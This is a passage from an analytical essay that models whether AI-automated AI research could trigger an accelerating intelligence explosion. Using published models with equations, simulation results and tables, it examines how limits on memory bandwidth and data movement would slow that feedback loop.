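Most models of this kind treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of those tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

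The tasks are complements, and three equations describe the loop:

speed of progress = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

share of tasks only humans can do = *A*^(−μ)

efficiency = *c* × *A*^η

Here *A* is the level of AI technology and *R* is research output. The exponent λ is below one if researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponents μ and η measure how strongly better technology raises capability and efficiency, while δ and *c* are constants. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

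efficiency returns: *r*_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: *r*_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with ever less compute, but the people who do the rest still limit research. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour could make research output only about 6 times as large as that of the human researchers alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as large if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Total research output cannot exceed what the humans and the AI systems would supply together, so it stops growing unless each chip does more work.

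The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Slow data movement mainly threatens the efficiency condition, because it limits how much work each chip can do.

### Where the estimates come from

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli measures efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year (a 2.5-fold yearly increase) and research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, growing at 0.86 (2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the central estimate of 1.07 given earlier, which has a wide interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

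Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to measure capability because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that AI completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the length of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left for people. Together with the substitution between tasks, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

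The capability estimate depends on how well these tests represent research. Tadepalli fits the distribution of long tasks to only 15 tasks that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, far less than projects that last for months.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
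| Both returns above one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. A more robust result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurs in 85% of draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress, but in none with the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

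Other estimates are also near even odds. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop can accelerate by itself at about 50%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Tom Davidson co-wrote all three Forethought papers and Tadepalli relies on some of the same studies of algorithmic progress.

Tadepalli's model includes compute only as the chips that run AI researchers. It contains no training runs or experiments, so *r*_E can't show whether slow links between chips would delay new models or whether AI researchers would run out of experiments. Tadepalli considers counting experimental compute as a research input, which would raise the growth of research effort to 1.15 per year and put efficiency returns at only 0.80. In the model, AI also never automates the last human task, and superhuman research judgement counts only as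 an efficiency gain, although other forecasts treat such judgement as a main cause of an explosion.

### Bottlenecks that weaken one link in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain of effects in which better algorithms raise AI capabilities, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so a shortage that halves the strength of one link halves the strength of the whole loop.

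Their paper lists five inputs that could become scarce: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data. Memory bandwidth is not one of them, but it affects how much useful work a chip does in all three uses of compute.

They also explain how progress can come in a spurt and then stall. Suppose that an AI system needs two processes, whose compute costs add up, and that AI researchers can improve only the second. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, then overall efficiency *A* follows

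1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

The same formula fits a chip that can't calculate while it waits for data. If the chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting, halving the arithmetic saves a quarter of the original time, halving it again saves another eighth, and even eliminating it would only double the chip's speed. On a chip that can calculate while it waits, reducing the arithmetic saves no time once memory is the limit.

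The other cause of stalling is a low ceiling on possible improvement, as with kernels. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in optimizing how models run, and less with new model designs, which have produced the large savings in bytes moved.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the loop's current strength, using Epoch AI's capability index. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain over a period when the company's models improved by 16 points. That is only 9% per point, even though the reported gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising. Their calculation is compatible with Tadepalli's because his conditions describe the long run, when AI does most of the research.

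### A penalty that stays the same size

None of these models has a separate term for data movement. The three cases below extend the published models by adding one to Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Their inputs are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose first that waiting for memory always cuts the output of the chips that run AI researchers to a tenth of what it would be with unlimited bandwidth. Efficiency is then ten times lower, but its growth rate is still 0.92, so *r*_E is still 1.07. At that growth rate, efficiency takes 2.5 years to rise tenfold, so the supply of AI labour runs 2.5 years behind where it would be without the memory wall.

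A constant penalty also leaves the acceleration unchanged. With an *r* of 1.07 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 8.2 months. If the penalty makes research half as fast, they take 16.4 months.

### Savings that only partly reach memory

A memory limit can do more damage if it grows as software improves. Let *s* be the share of efficiency gains, measured in doublings, that carries over to memory-bound work. If researchers find a way to do the same task with a quarter of the arithmetic but half of the bytes, they have gained two doublings in arithmetic and one in bytes, so *s* is 0.5. For AI researchers that are always memory-bound, efficiency returns then become

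*r*_E = *s* × 1.07

This falls below one when *s* is below about 0.93. If designers reduce bytes faster than they reduce arithmetic, *s* is above one and the returns rise until arithmetic becomes the limit.

The table uses the toy model's formula. In every row, the first doubling takes one month, to isolate the effect on acceleration.

| *s* | *r*_E | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
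|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.28 | 14% shorter | 7.5 days | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 20 days | 8.2 months |
| 0.93 | 1.00 | about the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 12% longer | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 83% longer | 19 years | 42 years |

An *s* of 0.5 would end the explosion almost at once, while an *s* of 0.8 would still allow a thousandfold gain in a year and a half. Progress shifts from accelerating to decelerating when *s* falls below 0.93, but crossing that threshold changes little in the near term.

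The difference is smaller still in Davidson and Houlden's model, where extra AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of experimental compute. Doubling their number makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With that adjustment, ten doublings would take 9.4 months if *s* is 1 and 11.8 months if it is 0.8.

The threshold is also uncertain because *r*_E is uncertain. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws. That share would fall to a little over a third if *s* were 0.8 and rise to about 70% if *s* were 1.2. An explosion would be somewhat less common than these shares imply, because it also requires high enough capability returns.

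There is little evidence on *s*. The savings from DeepSeek's V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash imply an *s* of about 1.4 for the weights and 2.3 for the cache. But under the least favourable estimate described earlier, a new method that cut training arithmetic to a third would shrink the model by only 10%, and *s* would be 0.1 for the weights.

Two features of Tadepalli's estimate make a low *s* less damaging than the table suggests. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate comes from prices, which already reflect time spent waiting for memory. If *s* applies only to the other half, which comes from training, it can fall to about 0.83 before *r*_E drops below one. Tadepalli also counts better performance on the same task as an efficiency gain. If a model of the same size and speed makes fewer mistakes, or needs fewer tokens to finish a task, the full gain also applies on memory-bound chips.

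The need to train new models creates another loss of this kind. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever progress becomes twice as fast, and that this uses up one doubling of software. They guess that each such speedup would otherwise take five doublings, so it would now take six, which barely changed their results. But once slow links limit the length of a run, halving the time makes the largest efficient run four times smaller. A developer would then need two doublings of training efficiency to keep the same capability, which raises the total to seven. Progress would still accelerate, but more gradually.

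### A floor on bytes per token

Now suppose that software can reduce the bytes read for each token only to some minimum. The most that tokens per second can then increase on the same chips is

largest gain = (bytes per token now / minimum bytes per token) / share of bandwidth now in use

In the earlier example, 128 dies read about 3.6 terabytes in each pass for 100,000 copies of V4.1-Flash, or 36 megabytes per token. If the minimum were 1 megabyte per token and the chips used 30% of their bandwidth, as real systems do, output could rise 120-fold (36/0.3), or about seven doublings, provided that the arithmetic per token also fell far enough to keep up. With an *r* of 1.07 and a first doubling of one month, AI researchers would reach the limit in about six months.

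How much progress accelerates before the chips reach their limit depends on how returns (*r*) change along the way. If *r* stays at 1.07 until the limit, progress speeds up for all seven doublings and then stops. If *r* falls steadily to zero, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it drops below one before software has completed half a doubling. The chips could still approach the same 120-fold gain, but with almost no acceleration.

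The one-megabyte floor is arbitrary, and nobody knows the true minimum. Each tenfold reduction, such as to 0.1 megabytes, would add only 3.3 doublings. A 120-fold gain is far smaller than the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for, so a floor this close would replace their ceiling as the main limit on the number of tokens.

However, a floor on bytes per token doesn't limit how much research each token accomplishes. If AI researchers also learned to solve the same problems with an eighth of the tokens, the 120-fold gain in output would become 960-fold. More capable models of the same size would raise it further. This case would rule out a large explosion only if research per token also stopped rising, and a limit on memory bandwidth is no reason to expect that.

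### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

Economists call the loss from working in parallel the stepping-on-toes effect. Two researchers may try the same idea without knowing it, or one may have to wait for the other's result. Davidson and Houlden set λ, the exponent for this effect, at 0.6, while admitting that they know of no good evidence for the value. They also assume that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that

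speed of software progress ∝ (thinking speed)^0.5 × (number of copies)^0.3

The second exponent is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Running 30 times as many copies makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while making each copy think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. A limit on thinking speed slows progress more than an equal limit on the number of copies. If slow memory cut the number of copies to a tenth, progress would be half as fast, compared with about a third as fast if it cut each copy's speed to a tenth.

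This changes how a developer should use its chips. The table applies the formula to the earlier figures for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 dies and compares each choice with running 200 copies. The last column shows the results if parallel work involved no duplication.

| Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Research speed, λ = 0.6 | Research speed, no duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
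| 1 | 657 | 657 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 520 | 26,000 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 315 | 63,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 101,000 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 2,700 | 41 | 112,000 | 0.79 | 1.33 |

Going from 200 copies to 2,700 raises total output by almost 80%, but slows research by about a fifth once duplication is counted. The ranking is the same for a company with thousands of such groups, because the extra groups multiply every row by the same factor.

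When memory limits speed, the best speed for each copy is (1 − λ) times the top speed of a single copy. With a λ of 0.6, that is 40% of the top speed, or about 260 tokens per second, and the 128 dies can run around 275 copies at that speed. If AI researchers coordinate so well that λ is 0.9, the best speed falls to about 66 tokens per second. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, because they could share what they learn more directly. With less duplication, a developer would lose less by running many slow copies.

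Duplication also reduces the value of some savings in bytes. Because V4.1-Flash has a smaller cache, the same dies can hold about 37 times as many copies of it as of DeepSeek-V3. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, that increase would make research only about three times as fast.

Tadepalli's 1.07 already includes this loss, because companies achieved their past efficiency gains by hiring more people, who also duplicated each other's work. If AI researchers could turn every efficiency gain into faster thinking instead of more copies, they would avoid the extra duplication, and efficiency returns would rise to 1.07/0.6, or about 1.8. Data movement limits how long that could last, because even 10,000 tokens per second is fewer than four doublings away. After that, developers would have to go back to adding copies.
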